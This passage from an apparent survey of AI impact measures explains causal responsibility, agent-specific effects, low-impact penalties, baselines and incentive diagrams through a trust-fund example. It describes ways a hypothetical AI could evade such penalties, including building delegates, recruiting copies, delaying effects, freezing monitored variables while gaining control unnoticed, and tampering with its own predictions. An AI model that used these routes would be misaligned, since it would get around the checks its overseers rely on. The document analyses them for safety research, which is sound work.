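- The event contains no unnecessary parts. Signing the contract may be a cause, but signing the contract and sneezing is not.

Suppose the trustees would have chosen B. If the second system had not signed, the payment would depend on whether the first one did. The first contract is therefore an actual cause, and so is the second.

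Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, quantify this as a degree of responsibility, 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other facts that have to change before the outcome depends on the event. A single contract has k = 0, so its responsibility is 1. With two contracts, one other fact has to change, so k = 1 and each contract has responsibility 1/2.

These figures apply when the trustees' choice is known. For uncertain cases, Chockler and Halpern define a degree of blame, which is an agent's expected responsibility given what it knew before acting. If the trustees would have chosen A, the contracts changed nothing, and responsibility is 0 in this model. A system that signs alone therefore has blame 3/4 × 1 = 3/4, the same as its contrast with silence. If two systems each know the other will sign, each has blame 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8.

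The two shares add up to 3/4 in this example, but the total varies from case to case. In Chockler and Halpern's voting example, a candidate wins 11–0 and each voter has responsibility 1/6, because five others would have to change their votes before that voter's own vote could change the result. These shares add up to more than 1. If the result is 6–5, each of the six winning voters has responsibility 1.

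Each system's share of responsibility also shrinks as more systems join in. If a thousand copies of an AI system each sign a contract for A, each has responsibility 1/1000. A rule that limited each system's responsibility would therefore give an agent that already plans to sign a reason to recruit others to sign too. Treating the copies as one group and removing all their contracts at once restores the 3/4, but this requires knowing which systems belong to the group.

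The result also depends on how the analyst models the situation. Suppose that once the fund accepts one contract, any later contract is void. If the model records only who signed, both signers still have responsibility 1/2. In a more detailed model that also records which contract the fund carries out, the first signer can have responsibility 1 and the second 0. Chockler and Halpern's example has the same structure. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first. Suzy's responsibility is 1 in the detailed model, but it falls to 1/2 if the analyst excludes cases in which Billy throws and misses because both have perfect aim.

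Halpern and Pearl see the dependence on a model as an advantage because it focuses the argument on which model best represents the facts. This is reasonable in a courtroom, where both sides can propose models, but less so for an automatic check on an AI system, where the choice of variables could decide whether the system passes.

Allowing any contingency can also produce strange causes. In one example, a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, but the assassin has already decided not to poison it. The original definition makes the antidote a cause of the person's survival, because survival would have depended on it if the coffee had been poisoned. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, proposed a stricter version that lets an analyst hold other variables at their actual values but not change them. Under this version, the antidote is no longer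 a cause by itself.

The stricter version also changes the verdict on the two contracts. Neither alone is a cause of the payment, but the two together are, and each is part of that cause. This describes the situation well, but we can no longer simply say that each system caused the payment.

Every version is hard to compute. In a general model, deciding whether something is a cause under the original definition is complete for a class of problems that computer scientists believe to be harder than NP, which already includes many problems with no known fast solution. Halpern's version lowers the difficulty to NP for a single event. This difficulty doesn't matter for a fund with two contracts, but it may matter a great deal in a model with thousands of interacting systems.

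### Influence through other agents

The agent's influence sometimes depends on how other people respond. If the agent waits and requests A, the trustees decide whether to honour the request, but if it locks the fund, nobody's response matters. A total score doesn't show this difference.

Researchers often separate routes of this kind with path-specific effects, which measure how much one variable affects another along chosen arrows in a causal graph. The analyst changes the first variable and lets the change pass only along those arrows, while the other arrows carry the values they would have had without the change.

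Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2023), in *Agent-Specific Effects*, argue that measuring an agent's influence by what would have happened otherwise can mislead when several agents respond to each other over time. They consider an AI system that recommends treatments for a patient with sepsis and a clinician who can override it. After a bad outcome, we may find that a different recommendation would have saved the patient. But the other treatment may have been no better, and the patient would have been saved only because recommending it would have prompted the clinician to step in.

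One path-specific effect for this case lets the changed recommendation reach only the clinician and keeps the patient's next state unchanged. But if the clinician looks only at the patient's state, this effect is always 0, even though the treatment changes the state that the clinician later responds to. Letting the treatment affect the patient's state fixes this, but the measure can then show an effect through a clinician who never overrides anything.

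Triantafyllou and colleagues' agent-specific effect compares three worlds:

1. The AI system takes the alternative action, and everyone responds naturally.
2. The AI system takes its original action, and everyone responds naturally.
3. The AI system takes its original action, but the clinician does what they would have done in the first world. All the AI system's later actions are those of the second world.

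The effect through the clinician is the difference in the probability of the outcome between the third world and the second. A path-specific effect uses only two worlds, so it cannot express this comparison.

In the fund example, the original action is silence and the alternative is a request for A. If the agent stays silent but the trustees act as though it had asked, the probability of A rises from 1/4 to 5/8. The effect through the trustees is 3/8, which is the whole effect of the request. If the alternative is instead Lock, the trustees may vote as before, although their votes no longer count. Copying those votes into a world without the contract changes nothing, so the effect through the trustees is 0, while the total effect is still 3/4.

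*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) also measures the missing effects, those that pass through the state of the world. It proves that the total effect equals the effect through all later agents, minus what would be gained or lost if the change did not pass through the states. For Lock, the first term is 0 and the second is −3/4, so the total effect is 0 − (−3/4) = 3/4, and all of it passes through the state of the fund.

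If the agent instead built a delegate that always chose A, an analyst who counted the delegate as an agent would attribute the 3/4 to it. How the total is divided depends on what counts as an agent, but the total itself does not. The total avoids Armstrong's objection about the boulder because calculating it only requires comparing payments with and without the delegate.

Agent-specific effects are difficult to estimate because two causal models can have the same graph and fit the same data, yet give different values for the effect. Triantafyllou and colleagues show that the counterfactual version has a unique value under an assumption they call noise monotonicity. This assumption requires that each variable's possible values can be ordered so that a higher value of its random component never produces a lower value of the variable, whatever values its other causes take.

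They tested the method in two simulations. In the first, six agents moved through a small network and tried to finish with two at each of three end points. They had built the causal model themselves, so they knew the correct answers. They examined 500 failed runs and found 854 alternative actions that would each have raised the chance of success by at least 0.75. Small errors in the agents' estimated policies reduced the accuracy of the estimates only slightly, but assuming the wrong order of values could reduce it much more.

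The second simulation was the sepsis problem, with up to 20 rounds of treatment and eight possible treatments in each. A trust parameter set how readily the clinician accepted the AI system's recommendations. The researchers used 100 failed runs at each level of trust and found 9,197 alternative actions that would each have raised the chance of success by at least 0.8. Even at a trust level of 0.6, close to 40% of the AI system's alternative actions had an effect of more than 0.75 through the clinician. The average effect through the clinician fell as trust rose. It reached 0 when the clinician accepted every recommendation, but the path-specific effect was still positive at that point.

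This is good evidence that a total effect can hide how much of it depends on other people's responses. It doesn't show how common such cases are, because the researchers selected only failed runs and actions with large total effects. They also had no true causal model for the sepsis simulation and had to assume an order for each variable's values. Five other randomly chosen sets of orders gave similar patterns, however.

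*Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemi, Lally and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "counterfactual influence" in a different sense. It studies what would have happened to a particular patient under another treatment. The further this imagined history departs from the recorded one, the less the record may reveal about it. In the paper, the record has influence if it still changes the probabilities in the imagined history. The term therefore describes how relevant the evidence is, and a high value does not mean that any agent had much effect.

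### When the contrast appears

The contrast depends on when the action happens. The table shows the effect of each course of action compared with waiting silently, and the largest difference the agent could still make at time 1 by choosing one action over another.

| Course of action | Distance from waiting silently | Largest distance between two actions at time 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Wait, then stay silent | 0 | 1/2 |
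| Wait, then request A | 3/8 | 1/2 |
| Take over, then request A | 3/4 | 1 |
| Lock A | 3/4 | 0 |
| Break down at time 0 | 0 | 0 |

The middle column measures exercised influence, and the last column measures the potential influence that remains at time 1.

The 3/4 for Lock is the score of the signature at time 0. An analyst can calculate it before the agent signs if they know the contract's terms and can estimate what the trustees would otherwise do, so it can help to prevent the signature as well as explain it later. After the signature, every request the agent makes scores 0. The trustees' votes also score 0, although before the contract a vote for A instead of B would have made a difference of 1.

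The contract itself still has an effect at time 1. If an analyst sets the contract to void in the causal model, the payment returns to the trustees' usual distribution, a change of 3/4. Nobody connected with the fund could void the contract, but an intervention in a model doesn't require anyone to be able to carry it out. An auditor who began at time 1 and examined only the actions of people and AI systems would find no influence over the payment.

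## Deviation from a baseline distribution of outcomes

The score of 3/4 for Lock covers one variable, which project receives the money. An analyst can pick out that variable because the contract is about it. But an AI system could change almost anything, and nobody can list in advance all the changes that would matter. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, proposed comparing the whole future with the system running to the whole future without it, and penalizing the system for the difference.

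### The objective and the world without the AI

Some goals are harmless in a weak system but dangerous in a powerful one. For instance, a powerful system with the goal of filtering spam could shut down the internet. Instead of adding exceptions to every goal, Armstrong and Levinstein give the system this objective:

U = u − μR

u measures success at the task, R measures the system's impact on the world, and μ sets how heavily impact counts. They cap u so that the system cannot justify a huge impact with an even bigger success. They wanted no cap on R, although their main formula for it cannot exceed 1.

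The comparison requires a nonzero probability that the system never starts. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine that the start signal travels along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. Let X be the event that the signal gets through. The penalty compares the probabilities of future worlds given X with their probabilities given ¬X. These are ordinary conditional probabilities instead of interventions, but the two should agree closely here because only the gas determines whether the system starts.

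People's reactions complicate the comparison between the world with the system and the world without it. If the signal fails, the designers will probably try again, so the system will soon be running in the baseline world too. News that the system is working might also affect economic policy or AI research, regardless of what the system does. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore suggest sealing the system in a box, mainly to stop people from seeing whether it is on.

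In the fund example, let u be 1 if the fund pays A and 0 otherwise, and let R be the largest change in any project's probability. If the agent never starts, the fund pays A with probability 1/4. Waiting and requesting A raises this probability by 3/8, and Lock raises it by 3/4. In every case, U is 1/4 plus (1 − μ) times the rise in A's probability. The agent locks the fund or takes it over if μ is below 1 and does nothing if μ is above 1, so it never prefers the moderate course of waiting and making a request.

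The obvious way to set μ is to start very high, where the system does nothing, and lower it until the system becomes useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warned that a million small reductions might change nothing and the next might lead straight to dangerous behaviour. The fund has no safe range of μ because both success and the penalty rise in proportion to A's probability. Squaring the penalty would create one, since the agent would then wait and make a request for any μ between about 0.89 and 2.67.

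### What counts as a difference

At the level of atoms, anything the system does changes the whole future. A useful measure has to ignore nearly all of these changes.

Armstrong and Levinstein's main solution is coarse-graining, which they nickname "twenty billion questions". They describe each possible world by a long list of variables and treat two worlds as the same if all the variables match. Each group of matching worlds is a cell. Their sample variables include the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Few people care about Io's rotation, but a system would struggle to gain much control of the world without disturbing at least some of several billion such facts. The penalty is the largest change in the probability of any cell v:

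R = max over v of |P(v | X) − P(v | ¬X)|

The system only estimates how its behaviour would affect the variables' probabilities, so nobody has to measure the variables themselves. Rough definitions are enough. For example, the stock exchange numbers could be defined as whatever signal arrives on a particular wire. If the exchange closed, the wire would carry noise, and that would still count as a change. But the list has to leave out anything tied too closely to the system being on, such as its own electricity use.

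Grouping worlds in this way does not by itself remove chaotic effects. Suppose an AI system makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter on election day. The voter gets apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob partly for that reason, and Alice wins by one vote. The winner's name is the kind of large-scale fact that the list would include. But the penalty compares probabilities that the system estimates beforehand. If the system cannot tell which breakfast would help which candidate, it estimates the same chance of Alice winning with or without its presence, and R is close to 0.

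In the previous section, an agent that moved the trustees' choice on by one place also scored 0, which was a defect. Here the zero is useful, because only accidental effects tend to cancel out in the estimate. However, the score depends on how well the system can predict, so a system that knew how apricots affect this voter would incur a penalty for the same breakfast.

Taking the largest change in any one cell also works badly when there are many cells. Suppose a million cells are equally likely without the system, and the system rules out half of them, which doubles the probability of the rest. Each cell's probability changes by one millionth, so R is only one millionth. The total variation distance is 1/2, because it is half the sum of the changes. Armstrong and Levinstein say that softer versions of the maximum could also work, and one of these seems necessary when there are billions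 of variables.

Choosing the variables is also difficult. *Low impact agency* repeats Armstrong's objection that a system could very slightly unbalance the Earth and so shift the orbits of the planets over a billion years. Measured by the mass displaced, this would be a far bigger effect than killing everyone. The variables therefore have to reflect what people care about, although the proposal was meant to avoid specifying that. *Low impact agency* argues that choosing them is still easier than specifying human values in full, since people who disagree about whether a war is good can agree that it is a big change.

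Armstrong and Levinstein offer other versions of R. One of them uses a large set of possible goals and asks how much it would matter to any of them to learn that the system was on, given some other facts S:

R = max over goals u′ and facts S of |E(u′ | S, X) − E(u′ | S, ¬X)|

With the four goals of the fund example and no other facts, Lock scores 3/4, the same as before. If one of the facts is that the trustees have privately settled on B, the score rises to 1, because the contract raises the probability of A from 0 to 1. This version also detects the agent that moves the trustees' choice on by one place, since that agent makes the fund pay B if the trustees have settled on A. But with enough facts about the unpredictable voter, the breakfast would also score 1, so someone has to decide which facts to include.

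Another version treats an undetectable system as a low-impact one. If no surviving evidence could show whether a certain person lived in nineteenth-century London, that person probably had little effect. The formal test gives an ideal observer a random sample of all the data from a later period, perhaps 50 years on. It records what fraction of the data the observer needs before the odds for or against the system having been on exceed 10 to 1. (Systems that are harder to detect get higher numbers, so a penalty would have to reverse the scale.) In the fund example, a payment to A is four times as likely with the contract as without it, so one payment is not enough evidence. If the agent locked two separate funds, the ratio would be 16, which is enough. But a signed contract in a filing cabinet would reveal the agent immediately, even if the contract had no effect on the payment.

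The most abstract version compares only the shapes of the two distributions. Without a powerful system, the future is probably spread over many possibilities, while a powerful system with a goal may concentrate it on a few. Lock, for instance, reduces the uncertainty about the payment from 2 bits to 0. But if the trustees would choose A with probability 0.7 and each other project with probability 0.1, a contract that gave B the 0.7 and each other project 0.1 would leave the shape unchanged, so this comparison would miss the contract's effect. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that a system might find a future that looks statistically ordinary but serves its goal.

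### Why Kullback-Leibler divergence becomes infinite

Kullback-Leibler divergence is another name for relative entropy, the measure behind causal strength:

D(P ‖ Q) = sum over worlds w of P(w) log₂ [P(w) / Q(w)]

Let P be the distribution of worlds given that the system never started, and Q the distribution given that it did. The signal failed in every world that is possible under P, so each of those worlds has probability 0 under Q. The formula therefore divides by zero, and the divergence is infinite however little the system does. Swapping P and Q leads to the same problem. Total variation distance stays finite, but it is always 1 because the two sets of worlds do not overlap.

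Coarse-graining removes this overlap problem by leaving the signal out of the variables, but Kullback-Leibler divergence can still be infinite. If the payment is the only variable, the divergence of Lock from the trustees' distribution is 2 bits, but the divergence in the other direction is infinite because Lock makes B, C and D impossible. Armstrong and Levinstein suggested using divergences with an upper limit but left open whether any would work.

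### Letting the intended effect through

A system with no impact at all would be useless. Armstrong and Levinstein's simplest remedy is to exempt the system's output from the penalty. If the system's job is to send a message, the designers arrange for another source to send a random message whenever the system is off. They then compare worlds that contain the same message. The penalty applies to everything except the message, so the message may still be dangerous.

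Armstrong and Levinstein's more selective remedy exempts a successful result from the penalty. Suppose the system recommends one of a thousand stocks, and a random pick replaces its recommendation if the system is off. A year later, the designers announce whether the chosen stock beat all the others. The penalty compares only worlds in which they announce a success. A random pick would succeed one time in a thousand, so these worlds could occur without the system, which only makes them more likely. Armstrong and Levinstein call the system a "probability pump".

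If the designers of the agent in the fund example exempted payment to A in this way, Lock would score 0. Given that A receives the money, the world with the contract looks almost the same as one where the trustees happened to choose A. That score is reasonable if the designers want A to get the money, but the penalty would no longer distinguish a polite request from a contract that nobody can cancel.

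Several low-impact systems could also combine to have a large effect. Armstrong and Levinstein describe two AIs that help aim a laser at an asteroid, each providing one coordinate. Each AI considers only worlds in which the other is off, where the laser misses anyway, so its coordinate has little impact. Together they deflect the asteroid. This could also happen by accident if 100 systems each raised A's probability by 0.0075. They would move the payment as far as Lock does, but no single system would score above 0.01. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making the systems indifferent to each other, but they call this a patch for one problem.

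### Three baselines

A world in which the system never started is only one possible baseline. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* compares three:

- The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent started.
- The inaction baseline is the world as it would be had the agent done nothing since the start.
- The stepwise baseline is the world as it would be if the agent did nothing from the present step on, with its past actions left in place.

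The starting-state baseline is the simplest, but it penalizes the agent for changes that would have happened anyway. This leads to interference, in which the agent stops other people from changing things. In the fund example, no project has any money at time 0, so the agent could keep its score at 0 by preventing the trustees from paying anyone.

The researchers tested this in a gridworld where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person. The agent could reach its goal in the same number of steps with or without disturbing the sushi. With the starting-state baseline, the relative reachability and attainable utility penalties both made the agent take the sushi off the belt. Neither penalty did so with the other two baselines. An agent without any penalty also left the sushi alone most of the time, so the penalty had caused the interference.

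The inaction baseline avoids interference because the person would also eat the sushi if the agent did nothing, but it can lead to offsetting, in which the agent undoes the good it has just done. In the vase-rescue test, the vase breaks in the inaction baseline, so it counts as a deviation for as long as it stays intact. Under most of the penalties, the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. The exceptions were mainly penalties that counted only irreversible losses. Lifting a vase off a belt is reversible, so the agent had nothing to offset under those penalties.

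An agent tasked with paying A could similarly collect its reward and then pass the money on to a randomly chosen project. Some offsetting is desirable, though. *Low impact agency* gives the example of a robot that opens a door to fetch groceries and ought to close it again. Undoing old changes is more dangerous because people may have come to depend on them.

The stepwise baseline penalizes each change once, when the agent makes it, so the agent gains nothing by undoing it later. All the penalties passed the vase test with this baseline. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses it for this reason, and because an agent that does nothing incurs no penalty.

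But comparing only the next moment misses delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, the damage is part of the new baseline. The usual solution is to simulate both worlds further into the future, with the agent idle in each. The baseline also fails when doing nothing is itself harmful. If the agent is driving a car on a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash at almost any moment. Spilling coffee in the car then incurs no penalty, because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

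The table shows the scores for the fund, calculated using the total variation distance between distributions of the payment. For the stepwise baseline, both worlds run forward to the payment with the agent idle.

| Course of action | Inaction baseline | Stepwise baseline, move at time 0 | Stepwise baseline, move at time 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait, then request A | 3/8 | 0 | 3/8 |
| Take over, then stay silent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
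| Take over, then request A | 3/4 | 0 | 3/4 |
| Lock A | 3/4 | 3/4 | 0 |
| Break down at time 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the agent does nothing after its first move, Take over scores 0 and Lock scores 3/4. Empowerment and the average attainable value rank them in the opposite order. The zero for Take over is accurate, because a takeover the agent never uses leaves the payment to the trustees. But it also means an agent could gain control of the fund, or of something far more important, and incur no penalty until it used that control.

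The stepwise baseline detects Lock only at the moment of signing. With the inaction baseline, the score is still 3/4 at time 1, even if the agent has since shut down.

### Armstrong's comparison of delegates

Armstrong, who had raised the problem of delegates, compared how well three impact measures withstand it. He asked whether an agent could build a delegate without being penalized, and whether the delegate would then help the agent avoid the penalty.

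| Measure | Can the agent build a delegate? | Does the delegate help it avoid the penalty? |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse-graining | Yes | Generally no |
| Relative reachability | Yes | Depends on the baseline |
| Attainable utility preservation | Probably | Yes |

Coarse-graining allows the agent to build a delegate because the new machine may not affect any of the listed variables. But the penalty applies as soon as anyone changes those variables, so the agent gains nothing by acting through a delegate. The conditional delegate from Armstrong's earlier argument gets around attainable utility preservation.

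Krakovna replied that this comparison mixed up two design choices, the baseline and the measure of deviation from it. She suspected that coarse-graining would also fail against delegates if it used a stepwise baseline, and expected attainable utility preservation to withstand them if it used the inaction baseline.

Armstrong later separated the two choices in his series of posts *Subagents and impact measures*. His results support Krakovna on coarse-graining. With a stepwise baseline, a delegate can neutralize even a penalty that concerns only the state of the world, because the baseline includes anything the delegate does while the agent is idle. But Krakovna was too optimistic about attainable utility preservation. A delegate mostly neutralizes a penalty on gained abilities even with the inaction baseline, so a designer has to get both choices right.

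With coarse-graining and the inaction baseline, a delegate that makes the fund pay A scores 3/4, the same as Lock. This combination therefore suits irrevocable processes that move the outcome away from the baseline.

### Outcomes that were already likely

Some processes settle an outcome while deviating little from the baseline distribution. Suppose the trustees would choose A with probability 0.97 and each other project with probability 0.01. Locking in A then scores only 0.03.

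This is a fair estimate of how likely the contract is to change the payment. But if the trustees like A this much, they would probably choose something else only after discovering a serious problem with A, and the contract overrides them in all of those cases. It also leaves them as powerless as the original Lock did, although its score is only a twenty-fifth as large.

A small benefit can outweigh such a small penalty. With μ at 2, the agent prefers silence to Lock by 0.75 in the original example, but by only 0.03 here. If signing also spared the agent a meeting, and that was worth 0.05 to it, it would sign.

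Other measures of deviation give very different scores for the same contract. The Kullback-Leibler divergence of Lock from the trustees' distribution is about 0.04 bits, but in the other direction it is still infinite, since B, C and D have gone from unlikely to impossible. The infinite score reflects the fact that the contract rules something out, but any contract that excluded even a remote possibility would get the same score. The version of R that takes other facts into account gives a score of 1 if one of those facts is that the trustees have turned against A. It has a similar drawback, because almost any action matters a great deal under some unlikely circumstance.

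Armstrong and Levinstein might not see the low score as a fault. Their probability pump relies on the idea that a result is fairly safe if it could easily have happened anyway. This is reasonable for a single stock tip, because everyone can change course afterwards, but less reasonable for a permanent contract.

### Effects that start late

A process can also begin long after the agent sets it up. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* handles such delays by simulating the world with and without the agent's latest action and taking a weighted sum of the differences at all later times. The difference k steps ahead has weight (1 − γ)γᵏ, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, so the weights add up to 1.

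With steps of one year and γ at 0.95, a permanent effect that starts in year 50 has a total weight of 0.95⁵⁰, or about 0.077. A contract that directs every yearly payment to A scores 3/4 if it starts immediately, but about 0.06 (3/4 × 0.077) if it starts in year 50. An agent that doesn't mind waiting could reduce its penalty by about 5% for every year it delays.

Raising γ to 0.99 increases the weight of the late effect to about 0.61. But the score then depends heavily on the system's predictions 50 years ahead, which may be poor. The simplest alternative is comparing the two worlds at a single later date, but this misses any effect that starts after that date. *Low impact agency* also considers judging a whole plan over a fixed period. The agent could then offset its effects within the period or delay them until after it.

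### Freezing the world at its baseline

Suppose the agent signs an irrevocable contract that makes the fund choose a project by lot, with a 1/4 chance for each. The trustees would have produced the same distribution, so the contract scores 0 under coarse-graining, total variation distance and Kullback-Leibler divergence in both directions. But the trustees' opinions no longer affect the payment, and nobody can stop the draw.

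Including facts about the trustees helps here too. If they have settled on B, the lottery reduces B's chance from 1 to 1/4, which gives a score of 3/4. An agent that could predict the trustees perfectly could still avoid this score by writing their future choice into the contract.

An agent has little reason to lock a lottery when it wants A. But a powerful system could benefit from freezing the listed variables, because it could then do as it liked with everything else. In a footnote, Armstrong and Levinstein accepted that an extremely powerful AI could take control of the world and set the variables to any values it wanted. They hoped that using billions of variables would expose the system before it gained that much control. This requires that the system can't gain control unnoticed, which the zero score for Take over gives us reason to doubt. A starting-state baseline makes the problem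 worse, because the ideal behaviour is then to keep the world in its starting state.

The system could also change its estimate of the baseline. It calculates R using its own predictions, so altering the part that makes them would alter the penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein warn against defining those predictions as the output of a particular box, because the system might modify the box. *Low impact agency* describes the incentive to do this as stronger than the incentive to tamper with an ordinary reward signal. A system that wrongly believed its actions had little impact would be free to pursue its goal in the real world.

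### Impact penalties since 2025

Armstrong and Levinstein's comparison of whole worlds remains mostly theoretical. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) points out that existing impact measures need to observe the state of the environment, which limits them to fairly simple settings such as gridworlds. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) says that researchers have mostly studied the side effects of agents built on language models during testing, for instance by replacing real tools with simulated ones.

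*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) makes an attainable-utility penalty one of five terms in an agent's objective. The penalty ranks fourth, below obeying people, keeping the off-switch usable and telling the truth, and above the task itself. The agent compares its expected situation after acting with its situation after an imaginary step in which nothing in the world changes. Under this comparison, the trustees' own decision in the fund example would count as a change, so the interference problem could return.

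In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) penalize a language-model agent when several overseers score its action very differently from a cautious default. Someone has to choose a default that is harmless, and they consider the method less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, also use the world without the agent as a baseline, but they compare how good each world is for people. An agent does harm if the result is worse than that baseline. To judge how much worse, they add a second reference point, the value of a very simple course of events that has no connection to human preferences. A robot that knocks over a vase makes the result slightly worse than the baseline, while a catastrophe undoes much of what people have built. In the fund example, Lock is beneficial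 if people want A and harmful if they want B, although the total variation distance is 3/4 in both cases. This distinction matters for safety, but drawing it requires some account of what people want, which a low-impact penalty was supposed to avoid.

Other recent work penalizes specific harms that the designers have defined. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studies language-model agents that do favours for each other, sometimes at the expense of an absent team. A penalty on harming the absent team reduced the rate of harm from 43.9% to 24.1% among favours set up as traps. The agents also became less helpful, and the share of favours they granted fell from 77.5% to 70.5%.

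*RLVP* (2026) penalizes actions that break rules a program can check, such as repeating a request that someone has just refused. In simulated administration and customer-service tasks, the penalty brought violations close to zero while the agents still completed most of their work. On a harder benchmark, harmful actions fell about sixfold, although the small model tested rarely completed the tasks with or without the penalty. A rule against signing irrevocable contracts would apply to Lock at time 0, even if the trustees were almost certain to choose A or the contract only took effect in year 50. But someone would have to think of the rule first, and it would not cover a machine that had the same effect without a contract.

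## Control and impact incentives in causal influence diagrams

Designers who don't want to write a separate rule for every danger can use causal influence diagrams to try to find out in advance which parts of the world a system will have a reason to control. The diagrams use the same causal models as counterfactual influence, but the analyst uses them to work out what an agent would do if it pursued its objective as well as possible, rather than to measure what a particular action did.

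### Drawing a decision problem

A causal influence diagram is a causal graph with three kinds of node. Decision nodes represent the agent's choices, utility nodes represent the quantities it tries to maximise, and ordinary nodes represent all other variables. An arrow into an ordinary or utility node represents direct causation. An arrow into a decision node, called an information link, means that the agent knows the source variable's value when it decides.

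*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a program that recommends how many calories a person should eat. The recommendation is the decision and the person's fitness is the utility. Fitness also depends on physical activity, which the program cannot observe. But physical activity affects the step count on a fitness tracker, which the program can observe, so the diagram has an information link from the step count to the recommendation.

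The graph shows only which variables affect which. An analyst needs a structural causal influence model to calculate anything. This is an ordinary causal model, with a function and a random factor for each variable, except that the decision has no function until the agent adopts a policy. Once the agent adopts one, interventions work as they do in an ordinary causal model. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected utility.

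A small version of the fund example leaves out Take over and assumes that the agent makes no request at time 1. At time 0 the agent either stays silent or signs a contract for one of the four projects. Square brackets mark the decision and angle brackets the utility:

```
                       (Trustees' choice)
                                |
                                v
[Move] --> (Contract) ----> (Payment) ----> <Utility>
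                                |
                                v
                       (Project B's jobs)
```

As before, the agent's utility is 1 if the fund pays A and 0 otherwise. Project B will lay off its staff unless it gets the money, but the layoffs do not affect the agent's utility.

### Value of control

The oldest of the three concepts comes from decision analysis. A variable X has positive value of control if the agent could do better by choosing how X behaves:

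max over π of E[U] < max over π and g of E[U with g in place of X's function]

π is the agent's policy, and g is a new function for X that may use only X's existing direct causes and its random factor. The gap between the two sides is the value of control. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, illustrates it with a player who wins 1 point for correctly guessing how a fair coin has landed. Without seeing the coin, the player expects 0.5 points. A player who could place the coin heads up would always win, so the value of control is 0.5.

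The graph alone can sometimes rule out a positive value of control. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) proved that X can have positive value of control only if a directed path still leads from X to a utility node after the analyst deletes every information link that an optimal policy can ignore. Suppose the calorie program also receives an estimate of walking distance, calculated entirely from the step count. The estimate adds no information because the program already receives the step count, so the analyst deletes its link. No path then leads from the estimate to fitness, so controlling the estimate would have no value. Controlling the step count could have value, because the program could turn it into an exact record of physical activity.

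In the fund diagram, the contract, the payment and the trustees' choice all have paths to the utility. If the agent could not sign anything, its expected utility would be 1/4. Setting either the payment or the trustees' choice to A would raise this to 1, so the value of control over each would be 3/4. But an agent that can sign a contract for A already has an expected utility of 1, which no further control could improve, so its value of control is 0 for every variable. Value of control measures the control an agent would still like to have, so it falls to 0 once the agent can determine the payment.

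It also includes things the agent could never affect. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) point out in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* that a chess program would always benefit from being able to make its opponent resign immediately, even though it has no way to do so.

### Instrumental control incentives

An instrumental control incentive covers only variables that the agent can affect and that matter to its utility. It is present on X if, for every optimal policy, some alternative decision d satisfies

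E[U with X set to X_d | pa] ≠ E[U | pa]

where X_d is the value X would have had after decision d, and pa is what the agent knows when it decides. The left-hand side is a nested counterfactual, because it puts the result of one imagined decision into a world where the agent decided something else. The agent still follows its optimal policy, and only X behaves as though the agent had chosen d.

For the agent that wants A, the optimal move is to sign a contract for A, which gives an expected utility of 1. Let d be silence. There would be no contract after silence, so the analyst leaves the agent's move unchanged but removes the contract. The trustees then choose, and the expected utility is 1/4. The two expected utilities differ, so the contract has an instrumental control incentive. The payment has one too, because after silence it would be whatever the trustees chose. The trustees' choice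 has none, because neither silence nor signing for another project would change it.

The difference of 3/4 equals the counterfactual contrast for Lock, but the definition depends only on whether the two sides differ, not on how much.

This incentive requires a directed path in the graph from the decision through X to a utility node. If no path leads from the decision to X, the alternative decision leaves X unchanged, and if none leads from X to a utility node, changing X leaves the utility unchanged. Conversely, if such a path exists, some model with that graph contains the incentive. In one such model, the agent chooses 0 or 1 and each later variable on the path copies the one before it. Choosing 1 gives a utility of 1, but setting X to the value it would have had after a choice of 0 gives a utility of 0.

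The incentive can be present even when the agent has nothing to gain by acting. If the trustees were certain to choose A, staying silent would be optimal, but the contract would still have an instrumental control incentive because the agent would lose all its utility under a contract for B. The incentive therefore shows that the agent's success depends on what it does about the contract, but not that the agent will sign it.

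### Impact incentives

Signing for A also ends any chance that Project B will keep its staff. The jobs have no instrumental control incentive because they do not affect the agent's utility, but every optimal policy in the fund example leads to layoffs. Carey's impact incentive covers this kind of predictable side effect as well as influence that serves the agent's goal. It compares X under an optimal policy π with X under a baseline policy π′:

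E[δ(X under π, X under π′)] > c, for every optimal policy π

The function δ measures the distance between two values of X, and c is a threshold that the analyst chooses. Both worlds have the same random factors, so any difference comes from the policies.

Let silence be the baseline, and let δ be 1 when the two values differ and 0 when they match. The contract always differs, so its expected distance is 1. The payment differs unless the trustees would have chosen A anyway, so its expected distance is 3/4. The jobs differ only if the trustees would have chosen B, so their expected distance is 1/4. Each variable has an impact incentive at any threshold below its expected distance.

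Because the random factors stay the same, this comparison also detects an agent that moves the trustees' choice on by one place, for which the total variation distance was 0. If an agent earned its reward by overruling the trustees, every optimal policy would change the payment every time, and the expected distance would be 1.

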